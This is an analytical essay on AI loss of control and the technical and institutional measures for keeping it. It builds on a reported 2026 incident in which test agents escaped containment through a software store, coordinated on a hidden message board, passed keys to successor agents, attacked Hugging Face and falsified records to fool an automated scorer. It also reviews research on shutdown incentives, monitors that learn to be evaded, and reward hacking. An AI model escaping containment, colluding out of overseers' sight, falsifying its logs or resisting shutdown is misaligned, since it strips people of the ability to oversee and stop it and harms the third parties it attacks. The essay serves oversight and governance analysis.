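By the weaker test that Uuk and colleagues use, OpenAI did lose control, because for nearly two weeks it wasn't reliably predicting or steering its agents. It had an off switch but didn't know it needed to use it. Uuk and colleagues also describe a scale by Stix and others that separates how severe a loss of control is from how hard it is to end. On that scale, a "deviation" is minor and easy to stop, a "bounded" loss of control is severe but can be stopped, and a "strict" loss is both severe and hard to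 stop. The attack lies somewhere between the first two and is best described as a serious interruption of control.

The incident might have been harder to end if the agents had tried to avoid being stopped. Theories of power-seeking AI predict that a system will preserve itself as well as gather resources. The agents did gather resources, and about two thirds of the 100 attackers whose reasoning METR had classified were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials in general. But many agents were willing to end their own runs for the sake of the group. One asked another to go ahead with an experiment only if it would accept "permadeath".

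Some of these agents had little to lose, since they thought they could no longer pass. Even so, their behaviour suggests that researchers who look only for self-preservation in individual systems may miss how a population of agents can keep gaining power as its members come and go, if they hand on what they have learned. The agent that started the message board gave its notes to a successor with more time left. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software store.

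The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the records it examined. All were small tests meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but METR could not rule out subtler changes that it had missed. If agents learned to falsify such records well, people who rely on them to decide when to intervene would face a more serious loss of control.

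### Whether separation would have prevented the harm

Effective containment would have prevented the breaches at all four companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic both thought they already had it. At Anthropic, the barrier was missing because of a mistake. OpenAI's agents got out through the software store, which they needed for their work. OpenAI has since removed the store from these environments. Any replacement will also have to let software in, unless developers are willing to test agents that can't install any.

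OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from each other so that they couldn't communicate. This barrier mattered as much as the one around the internet, because together the agents did things that METR thinks they probably could not have done alone. It failed for the same reason, since agents that share a service can use it to leave messages. Separating agents that run at different times would also have helped, because earlier agents left keys for later ones.

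For several days, the agents on the board were nearly isolated from people, and full isolation would not have made anyone safer. The agents took assignments from one another and asked one another for permission, and one that found a private key posted a warning on the board instead of alerting a person. People could have ended the attack before it reached Hugging Face if they had been reading the messages and understood them.

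## What technical control would require

OpenAI had a working off switch throughout the attack on Hugging Face, but that is only part of one of the four conditions that Chin and colleagues give for being in control. For a hospital that lets AI agents order its medicines, the conditions would be these:

- The staff can set goals and change them, for instance by switching to a better drug when a new trial comes out.
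- They have a working loop, in which they notice what the agents order, decide whether it is right and cancel it if it isn't.
- They have requisite variety, meaning enough different responses for the different things that can go wrong.
- The goals of the parts are sufficiently aligned, so that an agent told to save money doesn't run down a stock that another agent is building up.

Chin and colleagues don't think anyone can meet these conditions perfectly. They prefer trying to make failures recoverable to trying to prevent every failure.

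### Setting goals and changing them

People often have to change a small goal to keep a larger one. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. He can still have his holiday if he changes his route or books a later flight, but he may lose the holiday if he insists on his original plan.

AI can make it harder for an organisation to change its goals, even if the system doesn't resist the change. An organisation that has paid a great deal for a system built around one goal may be reluctant to replace it when the goal changes. Chin and colleagues suggest letting AI help set low-level goals, where mistakes show up quickly, but limiting it to giving advice on strategy, where a mistake may take years to notice.

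The harder problem is that a system may resist being switched off because it couldn't then achieve its goal. Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction and shutdown despite that incentive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyzes when a system would choose not to disable its off switch.

Suppose one of the hospital's agents is considering an unusual order. It estimates a 90 percent chance that the order is worth +10 to the hospital and a 10 percent chance that it is worth −20. The agent can place the order now or defer to a pharmacist, who will either allow the order or switch the agent off, which is worth 0.

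- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Deferring to a pharmacist who always judges correctly is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The agent does better by deferring to the pharmacist, even though nobody has told it to, because the pharmacist knows something about the order's value that the agent doesn't.

But pharmacists make mistakes. If she blocks a good order or allows a bad one with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 20, or 9 − 11*e*. This is more than 7, the value of acting without her, only while *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If she is wrong more often than that, the agent will act without her.

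The agent also becomes less willing to defer as it becomes more confident. If it is 99 percent sure that the order is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it defers only if the pharmacist's error rate *e* is below about 2 percent. An agent that is certain has nothing to gain from deferring, even if it is wrong.

A pharmacist who approves everything doesn't help either. Deferring to her is worth 7, the same as acting at once, and less if there is any delay. Careless approval therefore lets bad orders through and removes the agent's reason to ask.

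This assumes that the agent wants what is good for the hospital and is unsure what that is. An agent with a goal of its own might get its +10 whether or not the order was good for patients, and the pharmacist could only lower its payoff. So the game describes how one kind of well-meaning system would behave, but developers would still have to build one.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the system knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that even a system that shares the goals of a perfectly rational person will sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown, because it has information the person lacks. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the system defer less.

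In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows why it is hard to design an agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button. Such an agent would shut down when somebody pressed the button, would not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and would otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even to their own disadvantage.

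Part of the difficulty is that a small change can end an agent's indifference. A coin-collecting robot might be exactly indifferent between stopping early with 3 coins and stopping late with 10. If the late run offers 11 coins instead, the robot will prefer it to stopping early with 3, which gives it a reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. Thornley also proves that more patient agents will give up more to influence the button. This is unfortunate because an agent needs patience to do long tasks well.

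Thornley's proposed solution is an agent that can't compare every pair of outcomes. The robot would prefer more coins to fewer if both runs were the same length, but have no preference between runs of different lengths. Adding a coin to one run wouldn't make the robot prefer it to a run of a different length, just as an extra £100 a year won't settle the choice for someone who can't decide whether to be a doctor or a musician. Thornley and his colleagues have trained small agents in simple simulated worlds to choose roughly in this way, but that is still far from training an agent that manages a hospital's supplies to do so.

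In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi proposes giving an agent five separate values in strict order of priority. The agent would put deferring to people first, followed by preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and finally doing its task. No amount of success at the task could make up for disabling the switch. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation stays within a limit even if the agent has learned these values slightly wrong, and his proof covers agents that create other agents. But he shows that, because of the halting problem, no general method can tell whether an agent altered by an attacker will stay corrigible.

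These improve on hoping that a system will obey, because they give developers a goal. But nobody yet knows how to verify that training has given a large language model the right values in the right order.

### Noticing, deciding and stepping in

Safety engineers have studied failures of control for decades. Barrett and colleagues apply one of these engineers' methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to AI. STPA treats an accident as a loss of control over a whole system, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

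An analyst using STPA first lists the losses to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, including the commands they can give and the feedback they receive. The analyst then asks how each command could go wrong, and finally why somebody might give the wrong command or fail to give the right one.

Barrett and colleagues try this on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb plots in chat messages. The attack on Hugging Face also fits the method well, since it included every kind of mistake that STPA looks for:

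| What goes wrong with a command | In the imaginary agency | In the attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Staff leave a faulty agent in use | OpenAI let the tests continue after the alert on June 27 |
| Somebody gives it when it isn't needed | Staff update an agent that was working and cause new errors | Safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's own investigators |
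| It comes at the wrong time | Staff withdraw a faulty agent too late | OpenAI stopped the tests a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Staff put an agent back into use, wrongly thinking it is safe | OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, before managers understood that agents were communicating |

The reasons for such mistakes often have little to do with technology. Barrett and colleagues point out that people may know they should shut a system down and still not do it, because their business depends on it or they have staked their reputations on it. They may relax a precaution after a year without incidents, even if that was only luck. They may also still think of a system as it was before its last three updates.

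Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed the theory behind STPA, found that controls often decay in this way until some small event causes an accident. Investigators then tend to fix whatever caused that event but not the decay. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a new check whenever someone changes the system. They don't claim that STPA finds every danger, and they leave open whether it would work for AI much more capable than people.

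#### Noticing

Developers can look for problems by monitoring what a system does and writes, or by using interpretability methods to try to work out what is happening inside it. Agents produce far more text than people can read, so other AI models usually do much of the monitoring.

A monitor can read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that this caught much more cheating on programming tasks than watching the actions alone. But when they also penalised the model in training for reasoning about cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without writing about it. Using a good warning signal in training may therefore destroy it, though developers will be tempted to do so.

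Interpretability could help when a system's words don't match its behaviour. Researchers can already find and alter some of the internal signals linked to a model recognising that it is being tested. They can't yet determine a large model's goals by inspecting it, or say with confidence that it has no hidden ones. Barrett and colleagues think interpretability is better suited to studying a system during development than to supervising it once it is in use. By then, updates may also have changed the system since researchers studied it.

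Late or incomplete information can be as misleading as false information. Chin and colleagues give the example of a political party that stops campaigning in an area because an old poll showed it ahead, although it has since fallen behind because of a scandal. Similarly, a safety test from March is a poor guide to an agent that has learned from other agents since then.

#### Deciding

Someone who receives good information still has to know what it means. Chin and colleagues cite a theorem, by Roger Conant and the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, that a good controller must have a model of whatever it controls. The pharmacist doesn't need to understand every calculation behind an order, but she has to know roughly what will happen if she approves it.

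Requiring people to approve an AI system's output doesn't ensure that anyone evaluates it. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea advertised a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people thought mocked the country's democracy movement. Chin and colleagues write that an AI tool reportedly suggested the slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

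Relying on AI may also make people worse at judging it. Chin and colleagues describe trials in which people practised fractions with an AI assistant, which the researchers then took away without warning. These people solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had an assistant. If supervising an AI system has a similar effect, the supervisor will make more errors over time. In the off-switch game, such errors can weaken the system's incentive to let a human switch it off.

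#### Stepping in

Shutting a system down works only if it receives the command and obeys. Barrett and colleagues describe an AI that tampers with the check on who is giving orders, so that it can treat its real operator as an impostor. Shutdown also has to be safe. For example, a hospital can't safely switch off a system that runs its ventilators unless something else takes over.

Restricted permissions don't depend on someone noticing a problem in time. According to Chin and colleagues, an Amazon coding agent called Kiro deleted and rebuilt an entire environment in December 2025, causing an outage of more than 13 hours in one of the company's cloud services. An agent that could only propose deletions would have needed someone's approval first.

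People can only restrict actions they think of. OpenAI, for example, gave its agents permission to install software, and the agents used the software store to send messages. A permission is safe only if everything an agent could do with it is safe, and that is much harder to establish for an agent that is good at finding new uses for things.

### Having enough responses

In 1956 Ashby proposed his law of requisite variety, which he summed up as "only variety can destroy variety". *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an introduction to the idea, gives it as an inequality:

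V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances that could upset a system, V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, and K is the variety that passive buffering removes, as a thick wall dampens swings in outdoor temperature before they reach the thermostat. V(E) is the variety left in the results the controller is meant to regulate. The subtraction works if one measures variety in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities.

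A controller with only four responses might face 16 equally likely disturbances that each call for a different response. On average, it has to use each response for four disturbances. Two disturbances that get the same response lead to different results, so the controller can't reduce the number of distinct results below four. In bits, the disturbances' 4 minus the responses' 2 leaves 2 for the results. If only one result is acceptable, the controller can achieve it for at most four of the 16 disturbances, or 25 percent of the time.

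The controller could improve on this by learning 12 more responses. Alternatively, a barrier could keep out 12 of the disturbances, in which case K would be 2 bits and four responses would be enough.

#### Slow supervisors and fast agents

A controller also has to respond quickly and often enough. Chin and colleagues point out that a thermostat measuring the temperature once a year would be useless, however powerful the boiler. They imagine a security guard who sees a particular door only once every three minutes, which gives an intruder about two and a half minutes to break in unseen.

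People who supervise AI agents are in a worse position than the guard. If 1,200 agents each take one action a minute, they take 576,000 actions in an eight-hour day. A supervisor who can check one action a minute will check 480 of them, or one in 1,200. If a break-in takes 20 actions, the supervisor has a less than 2 percent chance of checking any of them.

An automatic monitor that picks out suspicious actions would help a great deal, but it would have to be very accurate. If it wrongly flags only one harmless action in 1,000, it will raise about 576 false alarms a day. The supervisor can't check that many, let alone find the real alarm among them. Adding more AI monitors solves the speed problem, but someone then has to make sure the monitors work.

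A system that handles many cases quickly may not be able to handle many kinds of case. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant dealt with 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, and it reduced its staff. Chin and colleagues report that service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and that the company started hiring again. They recommend giving AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps and keeping a way to do the work without it.

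Under Ashby's law, a supervisor needs separate responses only for problems that call for different ones, so a single stop command can handle every problem that an interruption would solve. One person with a stop button could control 1,200 agents that are sorting old photographs, provided that the person learns of a problem before it does lasting harm. The button would be much less useful if the agents were landing aeroplanes, because stopping them partway could itself cause harm.

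Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a controller *could* do from what it *will* do, and they count only the second as control. OpenAI's off switch therefore gave the company no extra control while nobody was going to use it.

#### When limits can replace a stronger controller

Containment restricts what a system can reach or affect, so its controller has fewer problems to prepare for. It can replace a stronger controller if people know which options are dangerous, can block them reliably and can do without them. For example, a hospital might let an agent order only from approved suppliers, up to a weekly spending limit. Nobody would then have to recognise a fraudulent supplier or stop a million-pound order, though the agent could still order the wrong medicine.

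Limits are a poorer substitute when the system can look for ways around them. If the system finds one, the controller faces all the disturbances the limits were keeping out, with only the few responses it had prepared. Containing a very capable system therefore requires a second line of defence that doesn't depend on the limits holding.

Limits also make a system less useful. An agent that can order only from approved suppliers can't help when those suppliers all run out of a drug. Chin and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which the rules that keep a part in line with the whole also make it less able to deal with surprises. They compare this to managing skilled staff, who may need freedom to find the best solution to a hard problem. The lost usefulness gives companies a commercial reason to loosen limits on AI agents, and each time they do, they need a controller that can handle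 more.

### Getting the parts to work together

The parts of a system don't all need the same goals. Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned if pursuing one helps achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk. Many pairs of goals are neither. A delivery company doesn't care whether its driver wants to learn the guitar, as long as he practises in his own time, but it does care if he wants to steal the parcels.

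This makes sufficient alignment easier to achieve than complete agreement about values, but only for systems with limited roles. An agent that orders medicines does not need to have the right views on art. When a system can affect more of the world, more of its goals matter to other people.

Developers mainly try to align AI systems through training that rewards the behaviour they want and discourages the rest. This usually works well enough for everyday use. But training rewards what developers can measure, which may differ from what they want. If the delivery company pays its driver for each parcel he scans at the right address, he can scan the parcels, keep them and still get paid. OpenAI's agents had similarly received rewards for results they got by breaking the rules.

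Human employees also know many rules that nobody has told them, such as not embarrassing the company. Chin and colleagues warn that an AI system may lack this knowledge and do the task exactly as stated. Training can supply some of it, but developers find out what is missing only when something goes wrong.

Nobody can yet confirm that training has worked, so some researchers look for ways to safely use AI systems they assume are untrustworthy.

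### Proving some of it beforehand

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system will stay within certain bounds. It can reduce the need to notice and correct problems, because it rules some of them out in advance. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining three things to do this for powerful AI:

- a mathematical model of the part of the world that the system affects
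- a specification of which outcomes are safe
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system will meet the specification if the model is right.

The hospital could use a small version of this. Suppose it uses at most 100 doses of insulin a day, deliveries arrive within four days, and its specification requires at least three days' supply at all times. A simple program outside the AI could place an order whenever the stock fell to 700 doses. The hospital would use at most 400 doses before the delivery came, so it would always have at least 300. This proof holds whatever else the AI does, as long as the AI can't cancel the order or give the insulin away.

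As with the insulin pump, the proof holds only if its assumptions do. If an emergency doubled use to 200 doses a day, the hospital would need 800 doses in those four days and would run out. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this limit and would allow guarantees that give a probability instead of a certainty.

Engineers already use formal verification for some software and hardware whose correct behaviour they can specify exactly. A general-purpose agent that writes emails, hires contractors and runs programs could affect almost anything, and nobody has a mathematical model that covers all those possible effects. In 2026, guaranteed safety is therefore a realistic aim for narrow systems and for the barriers around general ones. Guaranteeing the safety of general agents themselves is still a research goal, though computability theory doesn't rule it out.

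### Controlling many systems at once

Most of these methods work on one system at a time. Barrett and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of several AI agents acting on each other, and the off-switch game has only one agent and one person. Some measures get weaker when there are many agents, and some can fail completely:

| Measure | With one system | With a population |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | The supervisor can consider each request | Requests pile up and the supervisor makes more mistakes |
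| Shutdown | Operators stop one program | Operators must find every copy and variant, and whatever they have left for their successors |
| Restricted permissions | The agent lacks a dangerous combination of powers | Several agents may have that combination between them |
| AI monitors | A monitor can catch errors that the system misses | Monitors built on the same model may all miss the same thing |
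| Alignment training | The system does what its owner wants | Systems that each serve their owners may still do harm together |
| Formal verification | The proof covers the system in its modelled surroundings | The proof may not cover what other agents do to those surroundings |

Human approval can fail even if every agent is well-meaning. Suppose the hospital's pharmacist is wrong 5 percent of the time when one agent consults her, but 30 percent when hundreds do. In the off-switch game, deferring to her is worth about 8.5 in the first case and 5.7 in the second, compared with 7 for acting without consulting her. So an agent that would defer to her if it were the only one will bypass her when there are hundreds.

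Permissions, by contrast, fail when agents can combine what each is allowed to do. A hospital might give one agent access to patients' records but not to email, and another access to email but not to records. Neither agent can leak a record alone, but if they can exchange messages, the first can pass a record to the second, which can email it to anyone. The hospital therefore has to control what the agents can do as a group, which depends on every way they can communicate, including unintended ones.

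Alignment can fail between systems that have never communicated. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other's prices until one book cost more than $23 million. Each program followed its owner's rule, and testing either one alone would not have revealed a problem. The mistake did little harm because nobody had to buy the book. Programs that traded food or electricity might do much more harm before anyone stepped in.

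Using different monitors would reduce the risk that they all fail together, but market concentration makes this difficult. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 percent of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces in 2025. Even if a hospital buys its agents from one company and its monitors from another, both may rely on the same underlying model.

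Controls on a population of agents work best when they apply to the whole group. A limit of £10,000 a week per agent lets 1,200 agents spend £12 million a week, whereas a limit on the hospital's account caps total spending however many agents there are. Operators can also limit how many agents run at once, slow down the services they share, and delete shared files between runs so that one group can't leave keys for the next.

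They can also divide the agents into separate groups, as shipbuilders divide a hull into watertight compartments. Chin and colleagues recall that the Titanic could have stayed afloat with four compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five. Compartments protect a ship from damage in one place but not from a tear along the hull, and groups of agents have the same weakness if they all install software from the same store.

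## What institutional control would require

OpenAI could have stopped its tests after the alert on June 27, 2026, well before the attack on Hugging Face, but the staff on call thought this was unnecessary. An off switch is useful only if someone knows something is wrong, has the authority to press it, and wants to press it. Engineers can build the switch, but companies, governments and courts have to create those conditions.

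Competition weakens the incentive to press it. Suppose two companies each see signs of trouble in a new model. Carrying on would earn a company 6, but each company that carries on adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost both of them 100. Each company can then expect the following:

| | The other company stops | The other company carries on |
|---|---|---|
| This company stops | 0 | −4 |
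| This company carries on | 2 | −2 |

Each company does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both end up with −2 when they could have had 0. A fine of 3 for carrying on would make stopping the better choice. But if a regulator catches only one offender in ten, the fine has to be more than 20. The example also leaves out the harm the disaster would do to everybody else, which neither company counts among its own losses.

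### Three degrees of losing control

Stopping an AI system is expensive, so whoever can do it needs some idea of how serious a failure would justify it. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, try to put figures on a scale that runs from deviation through bounded loss of control to strict loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. None of the 12 is a deviation, which would cost less than about $1.4 billion, a limit based on the US government's threshold for a cyberattack of national importance. Eight are bounded, and the other four are strict because they end in human extinction.

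Stix and colleagues used one estimate of economic damage to measure both how severe a failure is and how hard it is to interrupt, so a failure that costs $50 billion in one afternoon looks the same in their data as one that costs $50 billion over ten years of attempts to stop it. An emergency planner would want to treat the two very differently.

By financial cost, the attack on Hugging Face was probably a deviation, since rebuilding some servers and replacing credentials is unlikely to cost $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control, partly to avoid false alarms. But they accept that small incidents may be early warnings, and that people may not notice the moment they lose control. A regulator could sensibly use the scale to decide how drastic a response should be, but would be unwise to wait for $1.4 billion of damage before investigating.

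### Rules about where agents work and what they can reach

Stix and colleagues think it is too early to base rules on a model's abilities or tendencies, because researchers don't agree which of these lead to loss of control, or at what level. They would rather govern three things outside the model. The deployment context is what people use the model for and in what setting. Affordances are the resources through which the model can affect the world, such as an email account. Permissions are what the model is allowed to do with those resources.

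A hospital that wanted an agent to order medicines would first ask whether a fault could spread, for instance to other hospitals with the same supplier. It would then ask whether the agent needs email at all. If so, the hospital would list everything the agent could do with email, including persuading a pharmacist to give it more access, and let the agent email only approved suppliers. Some uses might be too dangerous to allow. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, the armed forces and AI research itself as high-stakes settings.

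An advantage of this approach is that a regulator can check whether an agent has an internet connection without first determining its goals. Even that check can be hard to get right. Anthropic mistakenly believed that its test agents had no internet access. The approach also still requires judging what a model can do, because a connection that is safe for a weak model may not be safe for one that can find unknown flaws in software.

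Stix and colleagues expect that commercial and military pressure will keep expanding AI systems' access until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be a system with the wrong goals or a plain malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They want governments to prepare emergency plans and rules about acceptable uses, and to maintain them indefinitely. They don't quantify the risk, and their prediction that society will almost certainly face such a threat eventually assumes continued pressure to extend access, which laws and lawsuits could change.

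### What companies promise

Developers of the most capable models publish policies that set out which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out a system that the company said "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the promise to pause.

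Anthropic's main reason was the problem in the table above. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Any rule that requires a company to measure a danger and imposes burdens on it when the result is high creates the same incentive.

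Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders nevertheless think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. That goes too far, because employees and journalists can use a published policy to hold a company to account. But in defending the new version, Karnofsky concedes the critics' main point, that a company can rewrite its own promise when it becomes hard to keep.

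Instead of the old promise, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, contains commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay development until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.

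Anthropic will therefore delay when it has the least to lose by delaying. If three developers were within two months of one another and all had this rule, none would have to wait. Anthropic also aims to follow its stricter recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. This is more promising, since companies that will each stop if the others do are no longer stuck in the situation the table describes. But each would need reliable evidence about the others, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack such evidence. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

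Both leading companies paused some work in 2026, although no law required it. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around another restriction, OpenAI also paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools.

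These pauses show that companies sometimes stop despite competition. The attack on Hugging Face had changed their incentives, because another incident would have hurt their reputations and invited regulation. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. The pauses also came only after harm or a narrow escape, and a pause after the first failure would be too late if that failure caused irreversible damage.

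### Outside evaluators and safety cases

Outside evaluators can supply information that a company lacks or would rather not disclose. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and wants outside reviewers to comment on it publicly. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and their success shouldn't depend entirely on working for AI developers. They get a nearly complete version of the report and are asked to respond within 30 days. They can publish what they like, apart from confidential details.

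Anthropic must arrange such a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can also ask for one. The reviewers can criticise a decision but can't reverse it. Normally the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy have already approved the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and the Trust must also approve it.

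Embedded evaluators would work inside a company and see problems as they arise. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who had seen the alert on June 27 might have asked why the test was still running. But asking helps only if the evaluator can reach someone with the power to stop the test. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft, but an evaluator who works at a company's invitation can at most embarrass the company, and risks losing access by doing so.

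An evaluator also needs something definite to evaluate, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Anthropic similarly recommends that developers whose AI has extensive access to sensitive systems make a strong argument that the AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Once AI does much of the research behind such an argument, Anthropic wants developers to consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence.

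Developers usually plan to complete a safety case before releasing a model, which is too late to cover the risks during training. OpenAI's agents tried to reach the internet during training, and most of those on the message board in July ran on a model that the company had never released. A safety case for a training run would have to cover what the agents can reach, who reads the alerts and who may stop the run.

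The developer has to write the safety case before the model exists, yet even for finished models, OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour were sometimes far too low. A sensible safety case would therefore specify which results would prove it wrong. For example, a developer that expects an agent to attempt a break-in at most once in 10,000 tasks could agree to stop if the agent makes ten attempts in the first 10,000 tasks, and to resume only after an outside reviewer accepts a new safety case.

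Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers have to make such arguments and which arguments are good enough. It can't commit to meeting its own recommendations unilaterally, so someone else would need the authority to make every developer meet them.

### What governments can require

The US government has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four layers. Each company promises to do the following:

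- monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess them
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and see that problems are fixed.

The Accord covers training as well as release, and it involves the board in decisions that engineers might otherwise make alone. Its main weakness is that the auditor has to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and controls can do that without being good enough. For example, the alert at OpenAI on June 27 worked as intended and led staff to the right run, but the test still continued.

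Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the Accord also names no common auditor and no single method of testing. A company could choose an undemanding auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the deal a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance and might profit from stricter rules, but her question is fair for any system in which companies choose and pay their own examiners. The signatories accept that turning the four layers into law may make sense later. A federal task force that Trump announced on October 4 is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

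Some American states have already passed binding laws. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify and report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeated one. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3 million in about 40 minutes, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine.

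A duty to report incidents also begins only when a company knows an incident has happened. OpenAI did not learn of its agents' attack until a week after it ended. A reporting law would have helped more if it had covered the earlier signs of trouble in May and June, but under a law that broad, regulators would also receive many reports of trivial faults.

The European Union can compel developers to do more. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice lists loss of control among them. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue (about 11 days' revenue),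 or 15 million euros if that is more.

How much this covers depends on what counts as loss of control. The Code's definition is so broad that it could apply to an agent that buys something without asking. Stix and colleagues argue for a narrower reading, because the Code says a systemic risk has a significant impact on the European market. The Commission's powers are also tied to models that companies sell in Europe. They may be of little use against an unreleased model that runs in an American data centre, as most of the agents in July did.

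| Instrument | What it can compel | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own policy | Nothing that the company can't rewrite | Nearly everything |
| White House Accord | Nothing by law | The auditor, the tests and the response |
| California and New York laws | Publication of safety plans and reports of incidents | Whether to continue training |
| EU AI Act | Reduction of serious risks, and restriction or withdrawal of a model in Europe | Much of what happens before a model is on sale |

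None of these gives an outside body clear authority to stop a dangerous training run before the model is released. Governments could create that authority, but they would have to write a law that didn't immediately go out of date. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-moving tree. A law requiring developers to make an adequate safety case would probably last longer than one listing particular tests.

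### Rules for a population of agents

Most of these rules concern one developer and its models. In an AI population, agents with many owners deal with one another, and someone who is harmed may not know whose agent caused it. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know at first whose agent had harmed it.

Agents could carry identifiers, as cars carry number plates. A website could then check which company operates an agent and which model it runs on before letting it buy anything. If one of 1,200 agents misbehaved, the website could quickly block the other 1,199, which might have the same fault. But an agent that breaks into a system is unlikely to show its own identifier, and the agents in July used other people's accounts. Identifiers would therefore work only if most services rejected agents without valid ones and protected the valid ones from theft. They would also let companies trace what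 people do through their agents, unless only a court could link an identifier to a person.

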